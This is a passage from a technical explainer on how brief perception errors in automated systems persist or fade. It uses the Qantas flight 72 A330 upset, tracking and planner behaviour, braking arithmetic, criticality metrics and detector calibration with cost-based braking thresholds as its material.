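These rules handled a single spike, a sudden lasting error and a value that drifted steadily away. Further spikes during the 1.2-second hold also did no harm, but the rules failed if a second spike was present just as the hold ended.

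On flight 72, the first spike started the hold and disappeared too soon for the computer to reject the unit. A second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first had begun, and the computer accepted it as valid. With a false reading of 50.6° from unit 1 and a correct 2.3° from unit 2, the angle used by the computer jumped to

$$\frac{50.6^\circ + 2.3^\circ}{2} \approx 26^\circ$$

A median would have stayed close to 2.3°, because two of the three units were still correct.

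Averaging also made the false value look more plausible. The computers switched to a control mode without the stall protection if the angle in use was above 30°, so 50.6° would have turned that protection off, but 26° left it on.

The rate limit then prolonged the error. It was meant to limit the effect of sudden changes, but the computer had accepted the false value without applying it, so the angle the computer used could return to normal only gradually. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement in a simulation in which the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold. The angle stayed high enough to keep the nose-down command active for about 1.8 seconds.

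### Injuries and control authority

Two automatic functions responded to the false angle. The stall protection could move the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose) by up to 4° in those conditions. Another function, which counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed, could add 6°. Together they moved the elevators by the recorded 10°, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks did not affect the aircraft's pitch.

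The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were in their seats with their belts unfastened. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve of them had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes later.

The aircraft had several flight computers in case one failed, and each had two channels that made the same calculations and compared their results. The channels sampled the incoming data at slightly different times, so the spike briefly made their results differ. About two seconds after the pitch-down began, this mismatch caused computer 1 to lose control of the elevators. The computers that took over used the same algorithm and the same false data, and they commanded a second pitch-down less than three minutes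 after the first.

The second manoeuvre was weaker, with an elevator movement of about 6°, because the accumulated faults had by then switched the system to the mode without stall protection. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, which reduces the risk of the same coding mistake in both. But they worked from the same specification, so separate programming could not remove a flaw in the algorithm itself.

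The designers had restricted both functions near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the angle stayed too high for two seconds, by which time the one-second check would have rejected the faulty unit. The other function was inactive at low speeds or with the flaps or landing gear down. The ATSB judged it very unlikely that the same flaw could have led to a worse accident.

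### A rare failure that testing missed

According to the ATSB, flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340 in which this flaw changed an aircraft's flight path. The fault in the air data units was also rare, with three known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation. The unit on flight 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006, without causing an upset.

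One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That was within the certification limit for a "hazardous" failure, the category below "catastrophic", although a single event gives only a rough idea of the true rate. The flaw had been in the design since the early 1990s, when peer reviews, simulations and a safety assessment missed it. Airbus had considered that two units might give similar false values at the same time, but ATSB (2011) found that Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit in its assessment.

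After the accident, Airbus gave pilots a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved this way. It also redesigned the algorithm. An interim version changed the monitoring and filtering of five parameters, including angle of attack. According to the ATSB, all of Qantas's A330s had received it by November 2009.

### What kept each error going

In Tempe, each new label reset the tracking history, so the software kept losing evidence. Cruise's software instead chose a collision category from information at a single moment and, as far as the published analysis shows, kept it while evidence of a person under the car accumulated. The car stopped only because another part of the software treated the wheel data as a sign of a mechanical fault.

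On flight 72, the filtering rules prolonged the false value. The hold ended with one unchecked sample, and the rate limit then kept part of the false value in use after the spike had gone. This error would fade without correction, and at 37,000 feet the aircraft had room to recover. The Cruise car's error had no similar time limit, because the side-impact category stayed in force until the car completed the pullover or something else stopped it.

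Extra time would also have affected the two systems differently. Cruise's remote staff might have seen the pedestrian if the car had waited a few seconds before moving. The A330's computers did wait 1.2 seconds, but they then used the next value without comparing the three values again.

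## When does a brief misclassification change the trajectory, and when does it fade?

Each stage of the software between perception and the wheels can damp, preserve or amplify the error from a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording which happens at each stage. They count an error as a planning error only if it changes a quantity the planner uses, such as an object's class, position or predicted path. A label that is wrong for one frame, perhaps a tenth of a second, often has no lasting effect. It becomes dangerous when a forecast, track, manoeuvre or the car's own motion carries its effect into later frames.

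### Forecasts and tracks

A predictor uses an object's current label to forecast its movement several seconds ahead, so one misclassified frame can give the planner a wrong path for the next thirty frames. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper on prediction, gives two examples from Lyft's driving data. In one, a car in the middle of a junction, about 20 metres from the recording vehicle, was labelled "pedestrian". In the other, a pedestrian waiting to cross less than 10 metres away was labelled "car". A predictor that relied heavily on class might expect the mislabelled car to move about 4 metres in three seconds, while a car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 30.

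If the label is correct again in the next frame, a new forecast replaces the wrong one. That works only if the software still has the object's history, which Uber's software discarded in Tempe whenever the label changed.

A tracker can also link boxes that belong to different objects. Suppose two people pass each other one metre apart and the tracker swaps their identities. Each track then jumps one metre in a tenth of a second, an apparent speed of 10 m/s. Smoothing would reduce that speed, but the predictor would still receive a false burst of movement and, for a while, the wrong person's past positions.

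Such swaps are common enough to matter. According to *HiMAP* (2026), most reported trackers score below 72 per cent on IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker keeps each object's identity, yet nearly all forecasting methods assume reliable tracking. This mismatch was known by 2021, when *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* tested predictors with both artificial noise and the output of a real tracker. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) proposes sending the predictor the tracker's uncertainty as well as the positions. That should help when a position estimate is uncertain, but the method doesn't cover recovery from a completed identity switch, where the tracker may assign high confidence to the wrong object.

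### When the planner switches manoeuvres

Small errors can have large effects if two manoeuvres look almost equally good. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) models the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for how good an outcome would be.

In their example, a car two metres wide is driving down a road six metres wide, with a traffic cone somewhere ahead. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, driving past it has 0, and braking hard to a stop has −5 wherever the cone is. The cone is actually near the left edge, so driving on is better than braking by 5 points. But if perception places the cone in front of the car, driving on is worse by 5 points, and the planner stops the car.

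Suppose perception gives a probability $p$ that the cone is in the way. Driving on has an expected utility of $-10p$, so the planner switches to a hard stop when $p$ passes 0.5. A change in $p$ from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes the manoeuvre, while a change from 0.60 to 0.95 does not. Similarly, if a planner is choosing between passing on the left and on the right and their scores keep crossing, it may steer one way and then the other without completing either manoeuvre.

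### Manoeuvres that the car cannot undo

When a label is corrected, the planner can make a new plan, but it has to start from the car's current position and speed. For example, suppose a car is waiting to turn across an oncoming lane. Its software labels an approaching motorcycle as a roadside sign, and the car pulls out at 2 m/s². If the label changes to "motorcycle" 1.5 seconds later, the car has already moved 2.25 metres and is travelling at 3 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and hard braking, it needs about another 1.5 metres to stop. It may then be in the motorcycle's path, so completing the turn could be safer than stopping.

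The last moment for a useful correction depends on how hard the car brakes. Li and Yang simulated two cars travelling at 14 m/s that failed to detect a stationary obstacle. One was limited to braking at 4 m/s² for comfort and needed about 30 metres to stop, while the other could brake at 6 m/s² and needed about 20. For the car with the lower limit, their method rated a miss at 30 metres as worse than one at 20 or 25 metres, where the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. This ranking makes sense for avoiding a collision, but it would probably change if the planner also treated a slower impact as a better outcome, since braking at 20 metres still removes a lot of speed.

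### Motion that changes the next view

The car's response also changes what its sensors detect next. If it swerves towards the kerb to avoid an object that isn't there, a parked van may hide a real pedestrian who was visible from the original lane. Slowing down may instead give the perception system more frames in which to correct the mistake.

Open-loop tests can miss this feedback because the software processes a recorded drive, which its decisions don't affect. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, point out that such tests return the car to its recorded state at every step, so the effects of bad plans cannot accumulate. They used closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions changed what it sensed next.

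One study paired the same planner with two predictors built on the same underlying model. Trajectron++ used each object's position and motion, while HAICU also used the probabilities of the object's possible classes. In the illustrated scene, the planner swerved aggressively in response to Trajectron++'s poorly calibrated forecasts but stayed smoothly in its lane with HAICU. The study reported that HAICU generalised better to complex closed-loop scenarios. However, those tests used the nuPlan dataset, which contained no class uncertainty, so they do not show how much live class probabilities would help during a drive.

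### What makes an error fade

Tracking can suppress a brief error by combining each new observation with earlier ones. In an invented example, a tracker computes its class score as 80 per cent of the old score plus 20 per cent of the new one. A person's "pedestrian" score is steady at 0.9 until the classifier starts giving 0.1. After one wrong frame the tracked score is 0.74, so the tracker keeps the "pedestrian" label. The score falls below 0.5 only on the fourth wrong frame in a row.

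The same smoothing also slows recovery, much as the A330's rate limit did on Qantas flight 72. After ten wrong frames, the tracker in this example needs three correct frames to bring the score back above 0.5.

Replanning gives the software a chance to correct itself. If the planner runs ten times a second and the false object has disappeared by the next cycle, the car may follow the bad plan for only a tenth of a second. Inertia and the limits on the brakes determine how much the car's motion changes in that time.

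### How much speed does a false brake command remove?

Suppose that a false detection commands braking for $T$ seconds and that the controller limits jerk to 5 m/s³, as Uber's did in Tempe. Deceleration starts at zero and reaches $5T$ when the software withdraws the command. If the brakes release at the same rate, deceleration takes another $T$ seconds to return to zero. On a graph of deceleration against time, this is a triangle with base $2T$ and height $5T$, and its area is the speed lost:

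$$\Delta v = \frac{1}{2}(2T)(5T) = 5T^2$$

Integrating again shows that, when the brakes are fully released, the car is $5T^3$ metres behind where it would have been without braking.

| Duration of false command (s) | Peak deceleration (m/s²) | Speed lost (m/s) | Distance lost by full release (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
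| 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 13.7 |

With braking capped at 7 m/s², the formula holds for commands of up to 1.4 seconds. Longer commands reduce the car's speed by $7T$ m/s. The calculation assumes that the car is moving fast enough to lose that much speed and that its brakes follow the commands exactly.

Passengers would hardly notice the tenth-of-a-second command, but a one-second command slows the car by 5 m/s (18 km/h). A driver following 15 metres behind at constant speed would then be 10 metres behind and closing at 5 m/s, with two seconds to react and brake. Holding the command ten times as long removes a hundred times as much speed, so the duration of the command matters much more than the first wrong frame.

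Half of the speed loss happens after the software has corrected the label and withdrawn the braking command, because the brakes take time to release.

Flickering errors can also add up if the brakes don't fully release between false commands. When the false command is on for 0.1 seconds and off for 0.1 seconds, the brakes fully release each time, and the car loses only 0.25 m/s of speed per second. When it is on for 0.2 seconds and off for 0.1, deceleration rises by 0.5 m/s² every cycle and reaches 5 m/s² after three seconds.

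These figures depend heavily on the jerk limit. Uber's later limit of 20 m/s³ would increase the speed lost to 0.2 m/s for a tenth-of-a-second error and 7 m/s for a one-second error. Li and Yang cite a typical limit of about 1 m/s³, which would cut the one-second loss to 1 m/s but make genuine emergency braking far too slow. In one of their recorded scenarios, a phantom object led to a planned jerk of 76.4 m/s³ in the braking direction. A real controller with any of these limits would not have fully carried out that plan.

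Steering errors fade less easily. If the software briefly turns the wheels and then straightens them, the car keeps its new heading. At 20 m/s, a 2° heading error moves the car sideways by about 0.7 metres every second until the controller steers it back.

### Earlier methods for finding harmful errors

Standard detection scores count errors regardless of how a car would respond to them. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane can lower a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead. Researchers have tried to correct this by measuring how detection errors affect planning.

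Li and Yang compared how strongly the planner preferred the best action over each alternative before and after a perception error. Their score is the largest drop in that preference across the alternatives. In the cone example, the preference for driving on falls from +5 to −5, a drop of 10. They also split the error into a planning-critical part, which changes the comparison between actions, and a planning-invariant part, which does not. For the cone, the critical part accounts for only a third of the error's squared magnitude.

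Li and Yang show that measuring how much an error changes the planned path can mislead. A wide detour around a phantom cone changes the path a lot but does little harm, whereas a slight swerve may hit a real cone. They asked 10 drivers to judge which error was worse in 258 pairs of scenarios that the metrics ranked differently. The drivers agreed with the new score 82 per cent of the time when it was compared with a standard detection score, and 61 per cent, a fairly modest margin, when it was compared with an earlier metric based on changes in the planned path. The score also depends on the planner, so the same detector can get different results in different cars.

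Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to judge the danger while the car is driving. Their method begins after a separate monitor has noticed a perception failure. It compares the scene the car perceives with plausible alternatives, such as the same road with a missing vehicle added, and simulates the car's current plan in both. If $A$ is the risk in the perceived scene, $B$ the risk in the alternative and $\theta$ the highest acceptable risk, the relative scenario risk is

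$$\Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

This is the probability that the plan is dangerous in the alternative scene, given that it seems safe in the perceived one. A small error in the speed of a car about to cross the road may score higher than a large error about a car parked far away.

The method was tested on 100 simulated scenarios, including a flickering detection of a pedestrian crossing the road, and 24 of them ended in a collision. The best version raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 and gave five false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.86, compared with 0.39 to 0.43 for two older methods. The first alarm came an average of 4.72 seconds before the collision, though the median was 3.03 seconds.

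These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a real car. The plausible scenes were the true positions and speeds with small random errors added, so the method started with nearly the right answer. A real car would have to work out the alternatives from its faulty perception. The injected failures included missing and phantom objects, wrong speeds and wrong traffic-light states, but no misclassified road users.

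### Measuring errors by braking and steering effort

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure harm without needing a particular planner. They calculate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error:

| Metric | What it measures | "Safe" range | "Critical" from |
|---|---|---|---|
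| False Speed Reduction (FSR) | Total unnecessary braking for a phantom, over its lifetime | Below 1 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) | Hardest braking needed at any moment while a real object is missed | Below 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) | Least sideways acceleration needed to steer clear | Below 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

For a phantom at distance $R$, with closing speed $\Delta v$ and reaction time $t_r$, the braking needed in one frame is

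$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

To calculate FSR, average the deceleration needed in each frame that requires braking, then multiply by the phantom's total duration. For example, a car travelling at 8 m/s towards a stationary phantom 25 metres away, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, would need to brake at 1.4 m/s². MDR uses a similar calculation that allows for the missed object's acceleration, but takes the highest value.

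Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to three detection and tracking systems on the public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds. In the more detailed nuScenes results, 70 to 84 per cent of missed objects were "safe" by MDR and 76 to 93 per cent of phantoms were "safe" by FSR. The proportions varied by class and system. For one system that combined lidar and cameras, almost a third of the missed trucks on nuScenes (222 of 687) were critical or worse.

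One phantom stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It required no more than 1.6 m/s² of braking in any frame, but its FSR reached 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. In another scene, a phantom that lasted 24 frames and required moderate braking of 1.46 m/s² had an FSR of 17.5 m/s, compared with 9.5 m/s for one that required 6.4 m/s² for three frames.

Persistence outweighs intensity here partly because FSR multiplies braking demand by its duration. FSR is an index of that demand, not a forecast of how much speed the car would lose. The highest score was 200 m/s, which is faster than any road car travels. The recorded car did not react to the phantoms, so the same demand could recur frame after frame. A car that did react would slow down and replan, which would change the demand.

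The method probably also overcounts critical misses. Before scoring an error, it checks whether the car and the object could physically collide within five seconds, but it ignores lanes and road boundaries. About 90 per cent of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the car's path, and the median sideways distance was more than 20 metres. The original check kept 98 per cent of all misses. A stricter collision check kept only 2 per cent, but it could overlook collisions that depend on a later manoeuvre.

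Assuming a longer reaction time makes a miss more severe. Kaul and colleagues use 0.3 seconds, while Vassilev and colleagues cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars in California. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle 30 metres away at 14 m/s, raising the reaction time from 0.3 to 0.9 seconds increases the braking needed from 3.8 to 5.6 m/s², which changes the miss's rating from "moderate" to "critical".

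Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding cases to investigate, not for certifying a car as safe. The metrics do not separately score a correctly placed box with the wrong label. For a misclassified pedestrian, engineers would still need a test that includes the forecast and the planner.

### Perception error models

One way to run such a test is to put realistic mistakes into a simulator. Simulating every camera pixel and laser pulse takes a lot of computing power and may still be unrealistic. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed replacing sensing and perception with a model of the errors they produce.

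Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, developed a version based on data. If $\mathcal{W}$ is the real set of objects around the car, $\mathcal{E}$ the perception error and $DP$ the driving policy (the software that decides how the car responds), the response is

$$R = DP(\mathcal{W} + \mathcal{E})$$

A perception error model alters the list of true objects in a simulated scene. It might move a cyclist by half a metre, drop a track or change a label. The driving software receives the altered list as if it came from real sensors, and the simulator calculates what the car does next.

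Piazzoni and colleagues built their models from nuScenes data and used them to compare camera, lidar and combined sensors in simulated urban scenes. They note that misclassifying an obstacle does no harm if the car stops or steers around it anyway, but the same error can lead to a collision in another situation. Driving policies may also differ in whether they cope better with wrong labels or with phantom objects. The researchers expect long gaps in detection to be somewhat more dangerous than sporadic ones, even when the total number of missed frames is similar.

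The model therefore has to reproduce how long errors last as well as how often they occur. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the next nine frames after a miss would be one in a billion. But a parked van or low sun usually affects many frames in a row, and a simulator that treated frames as independent would almost never produce the one-second misses that can result.

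### What can control theory prove?

Simulations cover only the scenarios that someone runs. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead look for a mathematical guarantee that holds for every random error sequence their model allows.

The model switches between normal detection and missed detection according to a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on the current state, not on how long it has lasted. The measurements also contain Gaussian noise (random error that follows a bell curve). The car's motion follows linear equations, and the controller sets its acceleration in proportion to the measured errors.

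In their cruise-control example, the state $x$ contains the error in the gap to the car in front and the difference in speed. For each detection state $i$, $A_i$ describes how the controlled car's errors change, and $q_{ij}$ is the rate of switching from state $i$ to state $j$. The method looks for positive definite matrices $P_i$, which act as weights on the errors, such that

$$A_i^{T} P_i + P_i A_i + \sum_j q_{ij} P_j < 0$$

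for every state, where "< 0" means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. If such matrices exist, large weighted errors shrink on average, even when the effect of switching between detection and misses is included. The noise prevents them from shrinking to zero, but their mean square stays below a limit that can be calculated. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a controller that fails it may still be stable.

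This guarantee does not rule out a collision. If the desired gap is 5 metres and the mean-square error is at most 1 m², the guarantee allows up to a 4 per cent chance, at any given moment, of an error of 5 metres or more, which could close the gap. The true chance may be much lower.

Yan and colleagues compared their controller with three common alternatives in simulation, running each 500 times in the first test. When the miss rate was low, all four controllers stabilised the gap behind a car driving at constant speed. In the hardest test, misses were frequent and the car in front kept changing speed. Only their controller kept the gap stable, and collisions occurred in runs with the other controllers.

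The detector missed the car in front about 11 per cent of the time in the easier tests and 43 per cent in the hardest. The switching rates imply that the average miss lasted a quarter of a second in both, so the researchers made misses more frequent but not longer.

That limits how far the results apply. In this model, a miss has about a 2 per cent chance of lasting longer than one second, and a 16-second miss is practically impossible. Yet Kaul and colleagues found that a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. For some of that time, the detector may have found the vehicle but misplaced it, since they counted any detection more than 2 metres from the true position as a miss. Still, an obstruction or an unusual-looking vehicle could easily cause misses that last much longer than the model predicts.

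The controller also still receives an estimate of relative speed during a miss, so it can match the other car's speed even when it has no measurement of the gap. That estimate may not be available if the detector has lost the object completely. The analysis assumes that engineers know the switching rates and noise levels in advance, although both can vary with weather and light. It also leaves out phantom objects and wrong labels.

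It also doesn't cover bias, an error that stays in the same direction instead of averaging out. A related analysis, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), covers bias of limited size as well as random switching and noise. A wrong label can create such a bias if, for example, the predictor keeps placing a crossing pedestrian on a path along the next lane. But to apply this analysis, engineers would first need to know how large the resulting error could become, which depends on the predictor.

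## How much control should a confidence score have?

In Li and Yang's cone example, the planner switched from driving on to a hard stop when the probability of a cone in its path passed 0.5. A planner needs such a probability for every object. The detector's confidence score for each box could serve as this probability, but the score would then directly control braking. When the detector gives a score of 0.9, it would have to be right nine times out of ten, including at night, in rain and for objects that were rare in its training data.

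### Where the score comes from

For each candidate object, the network calculates one number per class, the logit, which has no upper or lower limit. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested two 3D detectors, one using cameras and one using lidar, that convert the logit $z$ into a score with the sigmoid function:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function turns a logit of 0 into a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 into 0.95 and a logit of 5 into 0.993. Training adjusts the network until labelled cars score high as "vehicle" and everything else scores low. The function has no term for how often the network has classified similar objects correctly, or for whether its training data included any. If a person pushing a loaded bicycle shares enough visual features with the cars in that data, the "vehicle" logit will be large and the wrong label will get a high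 score.

Many classifiers are overconfident, meaning their scores exceed their success rate. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) collects several explanations. Large networks can memorise their training data and assign it scores close to 1. The ReLU function, a standard building block of modern networks, also tends to produce high scores for inputs far from the training data. But some models with few parameters and plenty of data are also overconfident, and some recent networks are among the best calibrated, so size alone doesn't explain the problem.

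The detector's software can also change the scores after the network calculates them. In Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the network's raw scores for objects were too low, and later processing steps made them too high, according to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022).

### How to calculate expected calibration error

To measure calibration, engineers run the detector on labelled data and sort its detections into bins by score. In each bin, they compare the mean score with the precision, which is the share of detections that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

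$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{s}_b - \pi_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$, $n$ the total, $\bar{s}_b$ the mean score and $\pi_b$ the precision. An invented example with 1,000 detections gives an ECE of 0.07, or 7 per cent:

| Score range | Detections | Mean score | Precision | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.015 |
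| 0.5 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.040 |

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured an ECE of 8.6 per cent for their camera detector and 15.5 per cent for their lidar detector, although the lidar detector was more accurate. They counted a detection as correct if its centre was within 2 metres of the real object's centre, but a 2-metre error is enough to put a cyclist in the wrong lane. When they gave less credit to boxes further from the true position, the camera detector's ECE rose to 27.2 per cent.

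Engineers can reduce the error without retraining the network by fitting a correction curve to held-out data. Separate curves for each class cut the ECE to 3.0 per cent for the camera detector and 1.9 per cent for the lidar one. On data with simulated sensor faults and bad weather, the same kind of curves cut it only from 13.0 to 7.4 per cent for the camera detector and from 22.5 to 7.1 per cent for the lidar one. Beemelmanns and colleagues also adjusted each correction according to how closely the object resembled the training data, but with separate curves for each class this removed only another 0.2 of a percentage point.

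A correction fitted to the wrong data can make calibration worse. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) tested a detector whose ECE was 12.8 per cent on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A correction fitted to other COCO images reduced the ECE to 1.3 per cent, while one fitted to a different collection raised it to 14.2 per cent.

The effect of weather also depends on the detector. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of Faster R-CNN rose from 20 per cent in clear weather to 28 per cent in rain, while YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated in both.

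Any ECE also covers only detections that score above a particular threshold. One of the five detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared was the worst calibrated at a threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. Because the calculation includes only the boxes a detector produces, a pedestrian the detector misses completely doesn't affect the ECE.

### Rare objects and runs of frames

Suppose a detector produces 10,000 detections, and its scores are almost perfectly calibrated except for 20 people pushing bicycles, all of whom it labels "vehicle" with a score of 0.95. These errors add at most $0.95 \times 20/10{,}000$, or 0.19 of a percentage point, to the expected calibration error (ECE). The detector has an excellent ECE even though it misclassifies all 20 people.

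Averaging the error by class, as Beemelmanns and colleagues do, gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, but it helps less with an unusual kind of object that has no class of its own. Lane also notes that overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another, so that the combined data look well calibrated. The groups can simply be different parts of the image. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Kuppers (2020) found that one detector's calibration error depended strongly on where the object was in the image.

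The average also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or consecutive. Suppose a detector labels ten objects in each of ten successive frames over one second, always with a score of 0.9. If ten of these 100 labels are wrong, the detector is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero, however the errors are distributed. It could mislabel each object once, which tracking would probably smooth out. Or it could label nine objects correctly and mislabel the tenth for the full second, long enough for the car to act on the error.

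*The missing link* (2021), on building a safety case for perception, gives an example in which repeated position errors lead to a wrong speed estimate for an oncoming vehicle, and the car makes a dangerous left turn. The hazard comes from a sequence of errors, but the detector works one frame at a time. Engineers therefore need an extra formula to convert the error rate per frame into the rate of dangerous sequences, and that formula may change with conditions such as rain.

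### When is braking worth the cost?

Suppose for now that the car has a trustworthy probability $p$ of a real hazard ahead. Let $F$ be the cost of a false stop and $M$ the cost of a missed hazard. If the car brakes, its expected cost is $(1-p)F$, and if it drives on, its expected cost is $pM$. Braking is the better choice when

$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

This is a case of the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, as in an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the threshold is 0.8. In driving, a miss is usually far worse. If it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm ($M = 1000F$), the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.001, so the car should brake even when there is a 99.8 per cent chance that no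 pedestrian is there.

The harm each error does also varies from moment to moment. If another car is following closely and a false stop becomes ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 0.01. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) allows for this by giving each case its own threshold.

With a calibrated predictor, the rule gives the lowest loss on average across all predictions, according to *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024). But a threshold of 0.001 requires much better calibration than detectors usually have. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a score of 0.9, but it is ten times the size of this threshold. Published tests also rarely cover such low scores. Beemelmanns and colleagues used thresholds from 0.05 upwards, and the most common method, according to Kuzucu and colleagues, starts at 0.3.

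### Why designers raise the threshold

A car that decides ten times a second whether to stop makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in 10,000 is a false alarm, the car makes 3.6 false stops an hour. Few passengers would put up with that, and stopping this often may do more harm than it prevents, even if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false stop. If the car meets a real emergency once in 1,000 hours, it makes 3,600 false stops for each one, which together do 3.6 times as much harm as missing the emergency would. The harms would be equal at a false-alarm rate of about one in 36,000 decisions.

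False alarms often last for several frames, which reduces the number of separate stops but makes each one longer. If each alarm lasted five decisions, there would be 0.72 stops an hour.

The simple rule also compares braking now with never braking, but a car can decide again a tenth of a second later. Waiting costs almost nothing when the hazard is far away. At the last possible moment for a full stop, however, it is expensive. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers another 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so with braking of 7 m/s² it would hit the obstacle at

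$$\sqrt{2 \times 7 \times 2} \approx 5.3 \text{ m/s}$$

or 19 km/h. It makes sense to use a high threshold while there is time to look again (persistence filters rely on this) and a lower one as the time runs out. A high threshold at every distance is harder to defend.

Developers also notice false stops more easily than misses. *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that a phantom object often makes the car stop or swerve, so a test driver can report it. A missed object leaves no such sign unless the car nearly hits it.

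Some common tuning methods also set the threshold high. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calculate how many false alarms a developer implicitly accepts to avoid one missed object. Their method gives about 1.8 for a developer who maximises F1, the standard score that combines misses and false alarms, and 6.2 for one who maximises F2, which gives more weight to misses. Both are far below 1,000, although the comparison is rough because many false alarms never stop the car and many missed objects are harmless.

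Their preprint also shows that a detector with a fixed threshold can miss more objects when conditions change. They tested a YOLO detector on public driving images, aiming to miss no more than 20 per cent of objects. With a threshold set on clear-day images, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the 20 per cent target at night produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Many of those would probably be outside the car's path or be dropped during tracking, so this isn't a rate of false stops. No threshold could have recovered every object, because the detector missed 11 to 18 per cent of them even when it kept every box that scored at least 0.001.

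A short gap in detection can be enough to cause a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that, in simulated highway driving, the car hit the vehicle in front in 27.3 per cent of runs where that vehicle disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late.

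### Passing the full uncertainty to the planner

The expected-cost rule works only if the planner receives the small probabilities. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a classifier gives an object 0.95 for "plastic bag", 0.03 for "cardboard box" and 0.02 for "child". If perception passes on only the top label, the planner will drive over the object. With the full list, it would brake, because a 2 per cent chance of hitting a child is 20 times the braking threshold when a miss is treated as 1,000 times as bad as a false stop.

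This is the best argument for sending the planner every class probability, along with the uncertainty in position and speed. Doing so also makes calibration harder. Lane explains that the usual tests check only the most likely class, so a classifier can pass them while its other probabilities are wrong. In the example, the planner's decision depends on the 0.02 probability, which those tests would not check.

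Shah and colleagues tested whether this kind of information improves driving. Their planner receives each nearby vehicle's predicted position as a bell-curve distribution. It keeps the car out of the area that has a chosen probability of containing the vehicle, plus a margin for the size of the two vehicles. With a standard deviation of 1 metre in every direction and a chosen probability of 95 per cent, this area has a radius of about 2.4 metres before the margin is added. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the radius, so the planner has less road to use when the predictor is more uncertain.

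They paired this planner with the two predictors described earlier, HAICU, which takes class probabilities as an input, and Trajectron++, which does not. As a baseline, they added a simple predictor that assumes every vehicle continues at its current velocity. The closed-loop tests used scenarios from nuPlan in which the other vehicles reacted to the car, with forecasts of either three or eight seconds. The driving score combines measures such as progress and safety, and higher is better:

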